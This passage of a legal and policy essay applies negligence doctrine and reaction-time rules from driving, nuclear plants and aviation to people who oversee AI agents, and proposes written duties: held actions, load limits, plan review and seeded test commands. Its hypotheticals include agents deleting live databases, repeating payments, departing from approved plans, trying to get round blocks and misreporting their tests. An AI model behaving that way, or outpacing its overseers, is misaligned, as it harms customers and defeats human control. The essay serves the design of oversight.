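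An overseer's duty often does not depend on an exact estimate. With no automated check and a $50,000 loss, a careful check is worth its $1.50 cost as long as more than 1 prompt in 20,000 is dangerous. A deployer that is unsure whether the rate is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 10,000 therefore still knows that the check is worthwhile. Its own records may narrow the range, and Pandya mentions an argument that insurers have the best information for such estimates. Estimates matter most when the cost of the check is close to the expected harm it prevents. Weil argues that even small, unbiased errors in applying the formula can distort how much care people take. A defendant just below the required level of care may pay for the whole loss while one just above it pays nothing, so people who are unsure of the required level may take too much care.

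Some harms have no market price. In a 1987 case, Judge Richard Posner used the formula when he refused to hold a hotel liable after an intruder came through an unlocked door and assaulted a guest. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc*, a rewritten dissent, Johnson (2020) objects that this approach undervalues losses such as the victim's personal autonomy. An agent that publishes patients' medical records causes a loss of the same kind. The thresholds can also help here, because people can agree that exposing thousands of records is worse than losing $91,000 without saying exactly what the patients' privacy is worth. The thresholds help less when only one mildly embarrassing email is at risk.

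Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, objects more fundamentally that the formula adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. He argues that most people think it unjust to expose others to substantial risks they have not accepted merely for one's own benefit, even if that benefit is larger than the expected harm. Some judges have agreed. Weil quotes the English judge Lord Reid, who said in *Bolton v. Stone*, a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, that the difficulty of precautions should not count, and that if cricket created a substantial risk, people should not play it there at all. The cricket club won only because the risk was extremely small.

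*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* tries to answer part of this objection by comparing individuals before totals, starting with the person who would bear the greatest burden and the person who faces the greatest expected loss. In the 1970s Ford calculated that safer fuel systems would cost the car industry $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million of harm. But the cost was about $11 a car, while some drivers faced a much larger expected loss. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages after a Pinto exploded.

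This method can change the result for the engineer's employer. With the automated check in place, a year of careful checks on every prompt would cost $45,000 and prevent $24,750 of harm, so the ordinary formula does not require them. If 100 customers share the risk equally, each customer's share of the prevented harm is about $248. If the employer has a sole owner, that person would bear the whole $45,000, and the result stays the same. If it has 10,000 equal shareholders, each would bear $4.50, and the customers' claim looks much stronger. The engineer's two hours a day also count as a burden on one individual, although the engineer is paid for them. Checking only the six high-stakes prompts avoids most of this conflict, because it costs far less and prevents most of the harm.

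Even when the formula is applied sensibly, victims bear some of the harm. On the engineer's original figures, the automated check alone leaves about $41,000 of expected harm a year, which customers may have to bear even though nobody was careless. Weil argues that this encourages too much risky activity, because the people who profit from it do not pay for all the harm it causes. A deployer that never pays for those losses has less reason to ask whether it should use the agent for the task at all.

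Finally, courts rarely use the formula to decide cases. Wright found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and never used it to decide whether someone was negligent. Federal appeals courts cited *Carroll Towing* 57 times up to July 2002, 25 of them in Posner's court. Pandya agrees that judges do not usually explain the formula to juries, although lawyers still find it useful for arguing about what reasonable care means.

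This makes the formula more useful to a deployer writing a rule than to a lawyer predicting a verdict. A company whose spreadsheet showed it had saved $1.50 by accepting 83 cents of risk to its customers might be received as badly as Ford was. The company would be in a stronger position if the spreadsheet also showed how it used the time saved, such as by having its engineers read every request to change a live database.

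## Judging what the overseer did in an emergency

An overseer who notices trouble in time can still respond badly. Suppose a self-driving car returns control to the driver three seconds before it would hit a stalled lorry, and the driver swerves into a car in the next lane. Or suppose an engineer watching a live log sees an agent begin to delete a customer database and reacts fast enough to save it, but does so by shutting down the whole server, which corrupts another database. In a third case, an operator on a night shift is watching an agent that pays a company's suppliers. After five quiet hours, an alert reports that the agent is paying the same invoices again and that the next batch will go out in 40 seconds. The operator disconnects the entire payment system, and the company's staff don't receive their wages.

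Each of them would probably have chosen better with an hour to think. The sudden emergency doctrine addresses how much a court should hold the choice they made against them.

### What the doctrine allows

The doctrine began as a way for injured plaintiffs to show that they had not carelessly contributed to their own injuries. *Moran v. Atha Trucking, Inc* (1997), a West Virginia case, traces it to *Jones v. Boyce*, an English case of 1816 about a passenger who hurt himself jumping from a badly driven coach. The jury had to decide whether the danger made the jump necessary and whether he took proper care. Defendants later adopted the argument.

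Under section 296 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a sudden emergency that requires a rapid decision is a factor in judging whether a person's choice was reasonable. But acting carefully during the emergency does not excuse carelessness that caused it. The official comment, which the Supreme Court of Arizona quoted in *Myhaver v. Knutson* (1997), adds that a choice is not improper merely because it turned out badly, even if it would have been wrong for someone with time to consider it. Section 9 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) keeps the same approach.

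The standard is still reasonable care. Hollingsworth (1969), in *The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida*, stresses that the doctrine applies the reasonable person standard rather than making an exception to it, because a reasonable person with no time cannot reason as thoroughly as usual. The driver's swerve may therefore be reasonable even if an expert can later show that braking would have been safer. An operator who responded to the alert by muting it would be negligent even in an emergency. In *Graham v. Check* (2020), the majority of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania advised judges to stop calling the doctrine a "defense" in jury instructions, since an emergency is only one of the circumstances jurors must weigh.

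In *Myhaver*, the doctrine worked as intended. In November 1990 Elmo Knutson was driving through Phoenix when a car came out of a shopping centre and headed towards him in his lane. He accelerated and swerved left across a double yellow line into Bruce Myhaver's pickup, seriously injuring Myhaver. Crossing that line would ordinarily count as negligence almost automatically, but the jury found Knutson not liable, and the Supreme Court of Arizona upheld the verdict. There was no evidence that he had been careless beforehand, he had no reason to anticipate the other car, and his swerve was probably a reflex.

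A frightening situation is not always a sudden emergency. The Pennsylvania Superior Court's *McKee by McKee v. Evans* (1988) concerned Raymond Linden, who was sitting in a parked car outside his girlfriend's house at 2 a.m. when her former boyfriend drove up in a Jeep. Linden drove away, and the Jeep chased him for ten miles, repeatedly bumping his car, until he collided with an oncoming vehicle. The chase lasted 10 to 15 minutes and passed a police station. Linden agreed at the trial that he'd had other choices, and the court held that the jury should not have heard about sudden emergencies at all. The Arizona judges later drew three conditions from the decision:

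- The person was not negligent before the emergency.
- The emergency arose suddenly and without warning.
- The person reacted spontaneously, with no time for reflection.

### Time for reflection

Courts have not set a number of seconds that defines a sudden emergency. Hollingsworth discusses a Florida driver who had about two seconds to react. In *Noll v. Marian* (1943), which the Pennsylvania Superior Court discussed in *McKee*, an armed robber ordered everyone in a bank not to move. Eight to ten seconds later a teller dropped behind the counter, and the robbers fired and hit a customer. Pennsylvania's highest court accepted that the teller had faced a sudden emergency and could not be held to perfect judgment.

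Ray Moran had almost as much time, but the court didn't make the same allowance for him. He was driving home on an icy road at 25 to 30 miles an hour when he saw two coal trucks about 300 feet ahead, apparently blocking both lanes. At that speed he would have reached them in seven or eight seconds. He panicked, braked and slid into one of them. The judges in *Moran v. Atha Trucking, Inc.* thought he'd had time to consider other options. Time alone doesn't easily explain why the two decisions differ. A gun probably interferes with clear thought more than a distant truck does, and courts in different states may apply different standards.

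The driver with three seconds and the engineer with four clearly had no time to reflect. The operator's 40 seconds are harder to judge. They are plenty if the alert identifies the faulty agent and has a stop button beside it, but not if the operator first has to work out which of several systems is sending the money.

If the time is too short for any response, the doctrine is unnecessary because, as Hollingsworth explains, there is no conduct during the emergency to judge. An engineer who could not have pressed anything within 4 seconds can rely on the time test alone. The engineer who approved the 80th permission prompt cannot use the doctrine, because the agent would have waited for an answer.

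An emergency can also end before the harm happens. In *Knapp v. Stanford*, decided by the Supreme Court of Mississippi in 1980, James Stanford said an oncoming vehicle had forced him to put his right wheels on the shoulder of a newly resurfaced road. He steered back without braking, his wheels caught on the raised edge of the surface, and the car rolled over. His passenger, Robert Knapp, said that Stanford had been driving at least 90 miles an hour and that there was no other vehicle. The majority held that even on Stanford's account, the emergency was over by the time he tried to return to the road.

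Justice Walker, dissenting, thought the emergency was only beginning. Stanford had spent two to four seconds tilting towards a ditch in the dark, and his fear had probably increased. This is a reasonable objection to the result in *Knapp*, but it would help few overseers. Once a deletion is final, the engineer usually loses little by stopping to think for a minute. If the engineer instead rushes to restore the database and overwrites the only recent backup, a court could treat the shutdown as an emergency decision and the restoration as an ordinary one. Likewise, the operator may have had to disconnect the payment system within 40 seconds but did not have to leave it disconnected until morning.

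### Warnings and known dangers

Early one January morning in 2004, Michael Johnson hit a patch of ice near Telluride, lost control and slid into Richard Bedor's car. The jury found that he was not negligent, but in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013) the Supreme Court of Colorado ordered a new trial because the trial judge should not have given the sudden emergency instruction. Ice regularly formed there in winter, and Johnson had encountered it before and admitted he knew it might be there. Losing control was also not a deliberate response to an emergency, as an evasive swerve would have been.

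Justice Eid disagreed on both points. She reasoned that the weather was good and the rest of the road was clear, so knowing that one patch might be icy did not make the ice expected. She also noted that people can be negligent by failing to act. This second point is especially relevant to overseers, who often fail by doing nothing. If a court can blame an operator for failing to act when the alert sounded, it should be able to consider how little time the operator had. Requiring a deliberate response would protect an operator who pressed the wrong button but not one who was still looking for the right button.

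A danger can also seem sudden because someone noticed it late. In *Graham*, Larry Check drove into a junction before dawn as his light turned green and hit Francis Graham, who was already well across the road on a pedestrian crossing. Check first saw him at seven to ten feet, although he would have been visible from 54 feet. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that this was not a sudden emergency, because it seemed sudden only because Check had not seen Graham earlier. The court added that Check's failure to see him might not have been negligent, but a jury still had to decide that without an instruction that could lead them to lower the standard.

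An overseer may also have missed an earlier warning. The engineer may have missed a log entry about a plan to rebuild the database, and the operator may have missed duplicate payments that were on the screen for 20 minutes before the alert. What the driver should have noticed depends on what the car's developer allowed. A driver who had to watch the road should have seen the stalled lorry well before the handover. If the developer told drivers that they could safely look away, the handover may have been the first warning that a careful driver would have noticed.

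### Carelessness before the emergency

Some inconclusive evidence suggested that Johnson had been speeding, drinking or both. If he had, he might have helped cause the emergency. He would then be liable for that earlier negligence under the second part of section 296, however well he handled the skid.

A person who helped cause an emergency can still receive the allowance. Hollingsworth cites several Florida cases in which drivers hit children who had run into the road. Each driver contributed to the danger by being there, but the courts still approved the emergency instruction. Hollingsworth infers that only wrongful conduct, usually negligence, rules out the instruction. It is therefore useful to ask whether someone who had taken reasonable care beforehand would have faced the same emergency.

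One of those cases, *Midstate Hauling Co. v. Fowler* (1965), also shows how an emergency can distract from what happened earlier. A man driving a 72,000-pound truck at about 40 miles an hour was approaching a group of children. He sounded his horn and they moved back, but he did not try to stop until a three-year-old ran out, when it was too late. Florida's supreme court restored a verdict in the driver's favour. Hollingsworth thinks the driver probably did what he could once the child appeared, and that the jury should have focused on whether it was reasonable to rely on the horn.

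An operator who stopped looking at the payments because they expected the alert to report any problem was relying on it much as the truck driver relied on his horn. That may be reasonable if the deployer has tested the alert and it gives enough warning. It is much less reasonable if the operator knows that the alert has missed duplicate payments before. The engineer could have been negligent earlier by giving the agent permission to delete a live database with no way to delay or undo the deletion, and the driver by falling asleep.

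A careless act must also have contributed to the emergency. If the driver was speeding earlier in the journey but the car was travelling at a safe speed when it gave back control, the speeding probably did not contribute to the crash.

### Why some states dropped the jury instruction

Judges traditionally explained the doctrine to jurors in a separate instruction. The Supreme Court of Mississippi abolished that instruction in *Knapp*. Over 25 years, the court had considered about 27 appeals involving the instruction and reversed about 20 of the judgments because the instruction was worded or used incorrectly. The dissenters replied that trial courts must have handled hundreds of other cases without trouble.

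Colorado's supreme court followed in *Bedor v. Johnson*. It reasoned that the instruction was originally meant to help plaintiffs when any negligence of their own could defeat the whole claim, and that it had lost this purpose now that comparative negligence rules let jurors divide the blame. The instruction also repeated what jurors already heard about acting as a careful person would "under the same or similar circumstances".

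The court was more concerned that the instruction could mislead jurors. It did not define a sudden emergency, and they could take it to mean that the judge had already decided there was one and that the defendant had not caused it. A separate rule might also lead them to apply a lower standard, or to forget what the defendant did before the danger appeared. The Supreme Court of Arkansas abolished the instruction for similar reasons in *Wiles v. Webb* (1997). A logging truck had crossed the centre line and hit a car, killing two people, and the court thought the instruction had come close to deciding the case for the truck driver.

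Most states nevertheless keep the doctrine in some form, according to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania. Supporters think a well-written instruction helps jurors understand how the ordinary standard applies under pressure. North Dakota's supreme court has approved instructions that cover the driver's care both before and during the emergency. West Virginia, in *Moran v. Atha Trucking, Inc.*, made the emergency one factor within the instruction on dividing fault. Jurors can then give the person who reacted no share of the blame, a reduced share or all of it.

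Arizona allows the instruction only in rare cases, for emergencies that the person could not be expected to anticipate. Chief Justice Zlaket would have abolished it even in those cases. He argued that drivers who could not be expected to anticipate an event are not negligent anyway, and that the ordinary instructions already cover this.

That argument is also why abolition changes less than it seems to. A Colorado engineer can still tell the jury that there were only 4 seconds to act, and the jury must still decide what a careful person would have done in that time. The emergency remains one of the circumstances the jury considers, as the Supreme Court of Mississippi made clear, but the judge does not single it out.

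The concern about earlier conduct is the best reason for abolition, and it also applies outside court. A deployer investigating the lost database can make the same mistake as a misled jury if it starts its timeline when the deletion appeared in the log. Its investigators would then examine only 4 seconds of the engineer's conduct and miss the months in which someone could have changed the agent's permissions.

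### When handling failures is the job

The strongest objection to giving overseers this allowance is that a person hired to handle failures cannot call a failure unexpected. Several authorities support this objection. In *Myhaver*, the Supreme Court of Arizona quoted the leading American textbook on torts, which says people must be prepared for some emergencies when their activities make those emergencies likely. Drivers, for instance, must expect people and vehicles to appear suddenly. The same court held in 1993 that an event can be both unusual and foreseeable. In a 2011 Colorado case, a driver who had switched to four-wheel drive because she expected ice could not claim the ice was unexpected.

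Training may raise expectations further. In an Ohio case that the Pennsylvania Superior Court cited, a police officer fired at a getaway car and the bullet ricocheted and hit a three-year-old. The officer claimed a sudden emergency. That claim was for the jury to decide, and the jury could consider whether an officer should be able to anticipate and handle extraordinary situations. An overseer whose job description mentions stopping a faulty agent seems to be in a similar position.

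An operator can expect a kind of event without knowing when it will happen. Suppose the operator works 220 eight-hour shifts a year and averages three serious alerts. The operator can be almost certain that some will come during the year, but the chance of one is only about 1.4% on any given shift and about 1 in 35,000 in any given minute. Nobody can stay as alert all year as they would be in the minute before a known failure. Bank staff also know that robberies happen, and the court in *Noll* still allowed for the teller having only a few seconds.

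Overseers know that failures happen, so they have a reason to prepare. The operator should know how to stop one agent without disconnecting everything and should have practised doing it. The engineer should know which shutdown command is safe and how to reach the database provider. They had months to learn these things, so a court has no reason to excuse a delay caused by not knowing them, unless the deployer was responsible for teaching them and failed to do so.

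Not knowing when an emergency will come affects what the overseer can do when it arrives. The court should compare the operator with someone who has the same training and also has 40 seconds to respond after five uneventful hours. One of the Florida opinions Hollingsworth quotes takes this approach to drivers. Under it, drivers may have no time to weigh alternatives consciously, but they are still expected to respond as well as a driver of ordinary competence would.

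If the operator had practised stopping the payment agent and its stop button was on the screen, disconnecting everything may have been careless despite the pressure. If the deployer had shown the operator only how to disconnect the whole system, a careful operator would probably have disconnected everything too. The objection justifies expecting better preparation and more practised responses, but not judging the operator as if they had had an hour's notice.

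The driver has less opportunity to prepare. A deployer can stage a false alert on a quiet night, but most car owners cannot safely practice taking over three seconds before a crash. Knowing that the car might return control is a reason to stay awake and keep the controls within reach, but it does not give an ordinary driver the skills of a professional emergency driver.

### Starting more agents than one person can watch

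An overseer can make emergencies more likely by taking on too much. In *Graham*, Check argued that he could not have stopped even if he had seen the pedestrian at the earliest possible moment. He was driving well below the speed limit, but the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania thought this argument counted against him, because any speed is too high if it prevents a driver from responding to foreseeable events. An overseer who says "I was dealing with another agent" may similarly be admitting that they had taken on too much.

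Suppose each agent raises two alerts an hour at random times, and the engineer resolves them in the order they arrive, taking 3 minutes for each. The waiting times come from a standard queueing formula.

| Agents running | Alerts that arrive while the engineer is busy | Average wait before the engineer starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 30% | 39 seconds |
| 5 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
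| 8 | 80% | 6 minutes |

An alert that arrives while the engineer is busy is bad luck with one agent but usual with eight. An engineer who knew these figures and chose to start eight agents could hardly claim that two alerts at once were unexpected. With ten agents, alerts would arrive as fast as the engineer could resolve them, and the queue would tend to keep growing.

Starting several agents is not negligent in itself, any more than driving near children is. If most alerts can safely wait ten minutes, one person may reasonably watch eight agents. If some need an answer within a minute, the value of the extra agents has to justify the added risk, which is the comparison in the Hand formula. A plaintiff must also show that the number of agents affected the outcome. It did not if the agent deleted the database in 4 seconds and even an engineer watching only that agent would have been too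 slow.

The engineer has a stronger claim to the emergency allowance if the employer chose how many agents the engineer had to watch. The driving cases give little guidance on this because drivers usually choose their own speed. But Pennsylvania's courts describe a sudden emergency as a danger created at least partly by someone other than the person claiming the allowance. An emergency can fit that description if the employer told the engineer to watch eight agents. If two urgent alerts arrive together and the engineer sensibly chooses one, the harm done by the other agent does not show that the engineer was careless.

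The employer cannot claim the same allowance, because it chose the number of agents in advance and had time to measure how often they raised alerts and how long each alert took to resolve. If a careful employer would have seen that one person could not keep up, the employer was negligent before the emergency began. The person who suffered the loss may then have a claim based on the staffing decision, even if they have none based on the engineer's conduct.

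An engineer may sometimes share the blame. An engineer who could have paused agents when the queue grew, but kept them all running to finish early, made a choice much like Check's. An engineer without that power should still report an overload that the employer may not know about. If the engineer did report it and the manager replied that all eight agents had to keep running, the engineer has a good defense against the charge of earlier negligence, and the manager's reply is evidence against the employer.

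## Setting a duty that respects reaction time

An employer might instruct its engineers to watch the agent at all times and stop any harmful action. The engineer with 4 seconds to stop a deletion would almost certainly break that instruction the first time the agent did something harmful, however closely they were watching. Lawmakers and regulators have faced the same problem with drivers, nuclear plant workers and pilots, and some of their rules are based on how fast people can respond.

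### Driving no faster than you can stop

Under section 3361 of Pennsylvania's traffic code, drivers must go no faster than is reasonable and prudent in the conditions, and slowly enough to stop "within the assured clear distance ahead", which is roughly the stretch of road they can see is clear. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Controlling Speed* gives similar advice and adds that drivers may have to slow down in fog or rain, or at night when they can't use high beams.

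A car travelling at speed v covers a distance of v × t while the driver takes t seconds to react, and then v²/2a while it brakes at a rate of a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Suppose the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. With 60 metres of clear road, the highest safe speed is about 73 km/h. If fog cuts the view to 30 metres, the highest safe speed falls to about 45 km/h, so the driver has to slow down but does not have to react faster. A driver who needs 3 seconds to react could safely do only about 53 km/h even with the full 60 metres.

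The comparison with AI agents is weak in one respect, because a driver both watches the road and controls the speed, while the engineer may be watching an agent whose speed the employer chose. A rule for agents therefore has to apply to whoever controls the agent's speed, even if that person never looks at the log.

### Relying on workers only after a test

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to protect such systems with fire barriers, or with distance and automatic sprinklers. Some plants relied instead on workers to go to the equipment during a fire and operate it by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) is a nonbinding guide for the agency's staff on when to accept such manual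 actions. It covers reaction time in unusual detail.

The guide compares the time available with the time needed, including time for practical steps such as collecting equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action worked. An action is "feasible" if people can complete it in the time available, and "reliable" only if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

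This distinction would help the second engineer. A plaintiff might find an expert who once stopped a similar deletion within 4 seconds. On the assumptions used earlier, about 3% of people could do that, so the expert's success would show that stopping the deletion was possible, but not that an employer could reasonably count on it.

The NRC also wants extra time beyond what a crew needs in a drill, because a drill leaves out smoke, jammed doors and fear. In 2004, when the NRC was considering a formal rule that it later abandoned, a panel of experts suggested allowing twice the time measured in the drill. The guide warns against treating this factor of two as a general requirement.

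The right margin depends on how much people vary in speed. If stopping an agent takes a median of 10 seconds and the spread is 0.5, as assumed earlier, allowing 20 seconds is enough for 92% of people. If the spread is 0.8, 20 seconds is enough for only 81%. An employer can't learn the median or the spread by timing one capable engineer once.

The guide tells plants not to rely on a manual action until a crew has demonstrated it. Crews should repeat the demonstration periodically for complicated actions. During a fire, the workers should have no other duties that would interfere, such as firefighting. If a crew fails the demonstration, the plant can change the procedure, add staff or show that its estimate of the time available was too cautious. Otherwise it has to stop relying on people and use something like a fire barrier.

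The nuclear industry's own standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, takes a similar approach. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, an early edition helped designers decide whether an operator could perform a safety action or whether it had to be automatic. The 1994 edition, according to the same catalogue, based its time intervals on measured response times and aimed in part to avoid overburdening operators. The current version, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), covers how to calculate and validate time limits for manual actions.

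### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing assumed in its safety assessments for the 737 MAX airliner that pilots would take "immediate and appropriate" action if the flight controls moved without their command, according to Air101 (2019), an aviation news site quoting the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). MCAS, software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions, could cause such movement. It wrongly pushed the nose down on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

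The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how such assumptions had become part of the aircraft's certification. The pilots had not responded as Boeing's analysis expected. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said they had faced several alarms and alerts at once, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed manufacturers to assume how pilots would respond but did not clearly specify how to account for multiple alerts. The NTSB called for better ways to test these assumptions.

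The NTSB also said that its recommendations were not a criticism of the pilots. It was criticising a prediction about human behaviour that other people had made years before the flights. An employer makes the same sort of prediction if its risk assessment for an agent says that "the engineer will stop any harmful action". If nobody has tested that prediction and an engineer fails to stop a harmful action, the failure is evidence about the risk assessment as well as the engineer.

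One planned change to the aircraft also reduced what pilots had to do. Dan Elwell, a senior FAA official, said MCAS would be able to activate only once unless the original problem had been completely resolved, so a crew would not have to keep counteracting it. The equivalent for an agent would be to lock it out of the database after one blocked deletion, so the engineer doesn't have to catch every further attempt.

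### Handing control back to a driver

Some cars now drive themselves in limited conditions and let the driver look away from the road. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that it is in force in more than 50 countries and other contracting parties. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment allows up to 130 km/h if the car can also change lanes while bringing itself to safety.

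When such a car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it requests a takeover. If the driver does not respond, the car generally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. Ten seconds is longer than most drivers in the takeover studies needed to steer or brake, but shorter than the 15 seconds or more that drivers took to watch the road normally again. The regulation requires the car to do something safe if nobody responds, so it doesn't rely entirely on the driver being quick enough.

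Germany's Road Traffic Act lets the driver of a highly automated car turn away from traffic, as long as they stay alert enough to take over. The driver must take over without undue delay when the car requests it, or when obvious circumstances show that the system is no longer working as intended. The car must give the driver enough time to take over.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in protecting the person behind the wheel. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, that person is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. The protection ends a set period after the car demands a takeover. It is protection from criminal charges, so it doesn't settle who compensates an injured pedestrian. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the protection does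 not yet apply in 2026.

Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, compared the UK's proposals, before they became law, with French and Singaporean ones. They reject permanent human oversight as a general solution because it demands more attention than people can give and often cancels the benefit of automation. They also recommend testing takeover demands on real people to make sure that the person who becomes responsible can control the car. Without such tests, a law could transfer blame to the driver after a period too short for anyone to take control.

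Bazilinskyy and colleagues tested takeover requests on eight Dutch driving assessors in real traffic jams. A hidden driver controlled the car, which seemed to drive itself. The assessors were allowed to take their eyes off the road, but they generally kept watching and were ready to act. They were experts on a short trip, so the result is weak evidence of how a commuter would behave in the third month of using such a system. Some carmakers have paused these self-driving features, citing weak demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which the features work.

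### No duty to be faster than people can be

These rules limit the demands on people in two ways. The British Act excuses the person for a set period. The traffic and nuclear rules apply to the activity, which must either slow down enough for someone to respond in time or run without relying on a person until someone can.

Excusing the person works for a car because the car keeps driving safely in the meantime. But if an agent kept deleting a customer's data during an engineer's protected 10 seconds, excusing the engineer would not prevent the customer's loss. Slowing the agent down protects the customer, although it leaves open whether an engineer is at fault when the employer fails to do so.

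A fair rule for AI agents therefore needs two parts:

- An overseer has no duty to intervene faster than a trained and attentive person reliably can.
- Whoever sets an agent's pace has a duty to keep it slow enough for the overseer to respond, or to use a safeguard that does not depend on the overseer's speed.

Courts have not settled on this rule for AI agents, but both parts fit ordinary negligence law. A person is not careless for failing to do what no careful person could have done. Someone who knows about a human limit may also have to take precautions because of it, as the blind man on the railway platform did.

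The employer usually sets the pace by choosing the agent, its permissions and the number of people watching it. An engineer who chooses to start eight agents at once also sets the pace, as does a developer whose product carries out deletions immediately and gives the customer no way to delay them.

### Could the rule excuse carelessness?

An engineer who spent the afternoon watching football could correctly argue that nobody can stop a deletion within 4 seconds. Under this rule, the engineer would not be liable for failing to stop it, which may seem too generous.

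The engineer could still be liable for failing to do what there was time to do. If the log had shown the agent's plan to rebuild the database ten minutes earlier, football would not excuse missing it. German drivers must likewise respond to obvious trouble even if the car doesn't alert them. The rule also compares the engineer with somebody who is trained and attentive, so being slow because of a hangover doesn't lower the standard.

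In the remaining case, there was no earlier sign and the engineer was watching football instead of the agent. The engineer was careless but did not cause the loss, because an attentive person would have lost the database too. The employer can discipline the engineer for not watching, but making the engineer pay for the database would punish bad luck and draw attention away from whoever allowed an agent to delete a database in 4 seconds.

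### Could a firm speed up its agent to escape blame?

If the rule contained only its first part, a firm could reduce its liability by making its agent too fast for its engineers to follow, which would also make the agent more dangerous. If the agent takes four actions a minute, an engineer can read them all and might be negligent for missing one, and the firm would usually be liable for that negligence. At 20 actions a minute, the engineer has a good excuse for missing one.

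The second part removes this advantage, because a firm that speeds up the agent is itself in breach unless it adds a safeguard that works at the new speed. The evidence would also be easier to find if the firm's settings recorded the change from 4 actions a minute to 20, because a court would not have to reconstruct what an engineer was looking at on a particular afternoon.

A firm could still comply only on paper. It could delay every action by 60 seconds but send all 20 actions a minute to one engineer, who would have time to react to any one of them but not to read them all. It could also assume an "immediate and appropriate" response in its risk assessment, as Boeing did. The best protection against both is to adopt the nuclear industry's approach and let the firm count on a person only after tests have shown that people can do the job at the agent's normal speed.

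Some agents are useful only because they are fast. An agent that defends a network against an attack might do more harm by waiting for approval than by making an occasional mistake. The nuclear standard is a better model for such agents than the traffic rule, which gives the driver no alternative to slowing down. When people can't act in time, a nuclear plant has to use an automatic safeguard instead of relying on an operator. The firm could, for example, let the agent disconnect a computer instantly but not erase one.

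### A duty for the engineer and the employer

For the engineer who supervises a coding agent, the employer could put the duty in writing like this:

1. **Held actions.** The agent may not delete or overwrite live data, change backups or permissions, send customer data outside the company or alter a live system until the engineer approves. If nobody answers, the action does not happen. An automated check screens everything, including the held actions.
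2. **Load.** One engineer receives at most six held actions an hour. If there are more, the agent waits.
3. **Plans.** Before any task that could affect a live system, the engineer reads the agent's plan, which must name the systems it will change. Approving the plan does not approve the held actions in it.
4. **Stopping.** The engineer stops the agent if it attempts a held action that was not in the plan, tries to get round a block, or makes a false statement about its data, its tests or the systems it is using. Work restarts from a new plan.
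5. **Tests.** Three times a week, the employer adds a harmless copy of a dangerous command to the held actions. It tells the engineer afterwards which ones these were.

The employer is responsible for making each step possible and the engineer for carrying it out. Most of the steps build on what developers already do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. The study found that they supervised agents mostly by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent and reviewing the results. The sample is small and consists of heavy users at well-resourced firms, so it is better evidence of what skilled people find workable than of what most people do.

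**Held actions.** One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, another used the default settings, and a third worked with an agent that a different team had set up. An engineer's protection should not depend on these differences, so the employer should write the list.

If the deletion goes ahead after 60 seconds without an answer, the engineer still has to be at the desk and respond in time to stop it. If the deletion is cancelled instead, an engineer who is at lunch delays the work but loses no data. A car that stops itself when its driver doesn't respond works the same way.

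The engineer also has to understand the request. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it, and that developers should display the few cues that reveal a problem, not everything the agent does. They describe a biologist who checked an agent's analysis of a walking fly by looking at a plot of its left and right legs. If the two lines don't alternate, something is wrong. For a database command, useful cues would be whether the database is live, how many records the command affects and whether a separate backup exists.

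Such cues don't reveal every mistake. In the same laboratory, an agent could shift all its labels by one video frame and still produce a plot that looked right. The employer should therefore choose cues for the particular harm it wants to prevent and not treat a normal-looking display as proof that the work is correct.

A careful check takes about a minute. Doubling that, as the nuclear experts suggested, gives two minutes for each held action, so a limit of six an hour would take up 12 minutes of each hour. That limit allows 48 held actions over an eight-hour day. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of dangerous commands.

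The interviewed developers skimmed agent-written work when there was a lot of it, but the study did not measure how much work makes people start skimming. The figure of six an hour is therefore a judgement, and the employer should lower it if the test results are poor.

The first engineer's 120 prompts a day come to 15 an hour, well over the limit. But only about six a day could change a live system, so the engineer will rarely come near the limit once the automated check handles the rest. If the held actions arrived at random, more than six would arrive in one hour about once in 70,000 hours. In practice they will sometimes come in bursts, such as during a large migration the engineer has planned. An unexpected burst is a reason to stop the agent and find out what it is doing.

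The second engineer's agent would exceed the limit of 50 within the first hour. If one in 20 of its actions could do serious damage, it would produce 60 held actions an hour. An engineer who did nothing else might read one a minute, but only for a while. The employer could run the agent at a tenth of its speed, and could also make most of those actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted data for several working days, and hold only the rest.

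An engineer who reviews a plan before the agent starts can take as long as a proper reading needs. Users also seem more willing to object at this stage, since they reject plans far more often than permission prompts. Several developers in the interview study put effort into planning so they would have less to review and repair later. They also split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. The researchers think this may be why the developers rarely felt they needed to watch the agent live.

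But many of the developers also treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent went on to do. One said that he looked only at the plan and the result and did not care what happened in between. An agent can depart from its plan, and a deletion it improvises halfway through a task will not be in the plan. So approving a plan should not count as approving the held actions, and the display should highlight any held action the plan did not mention.

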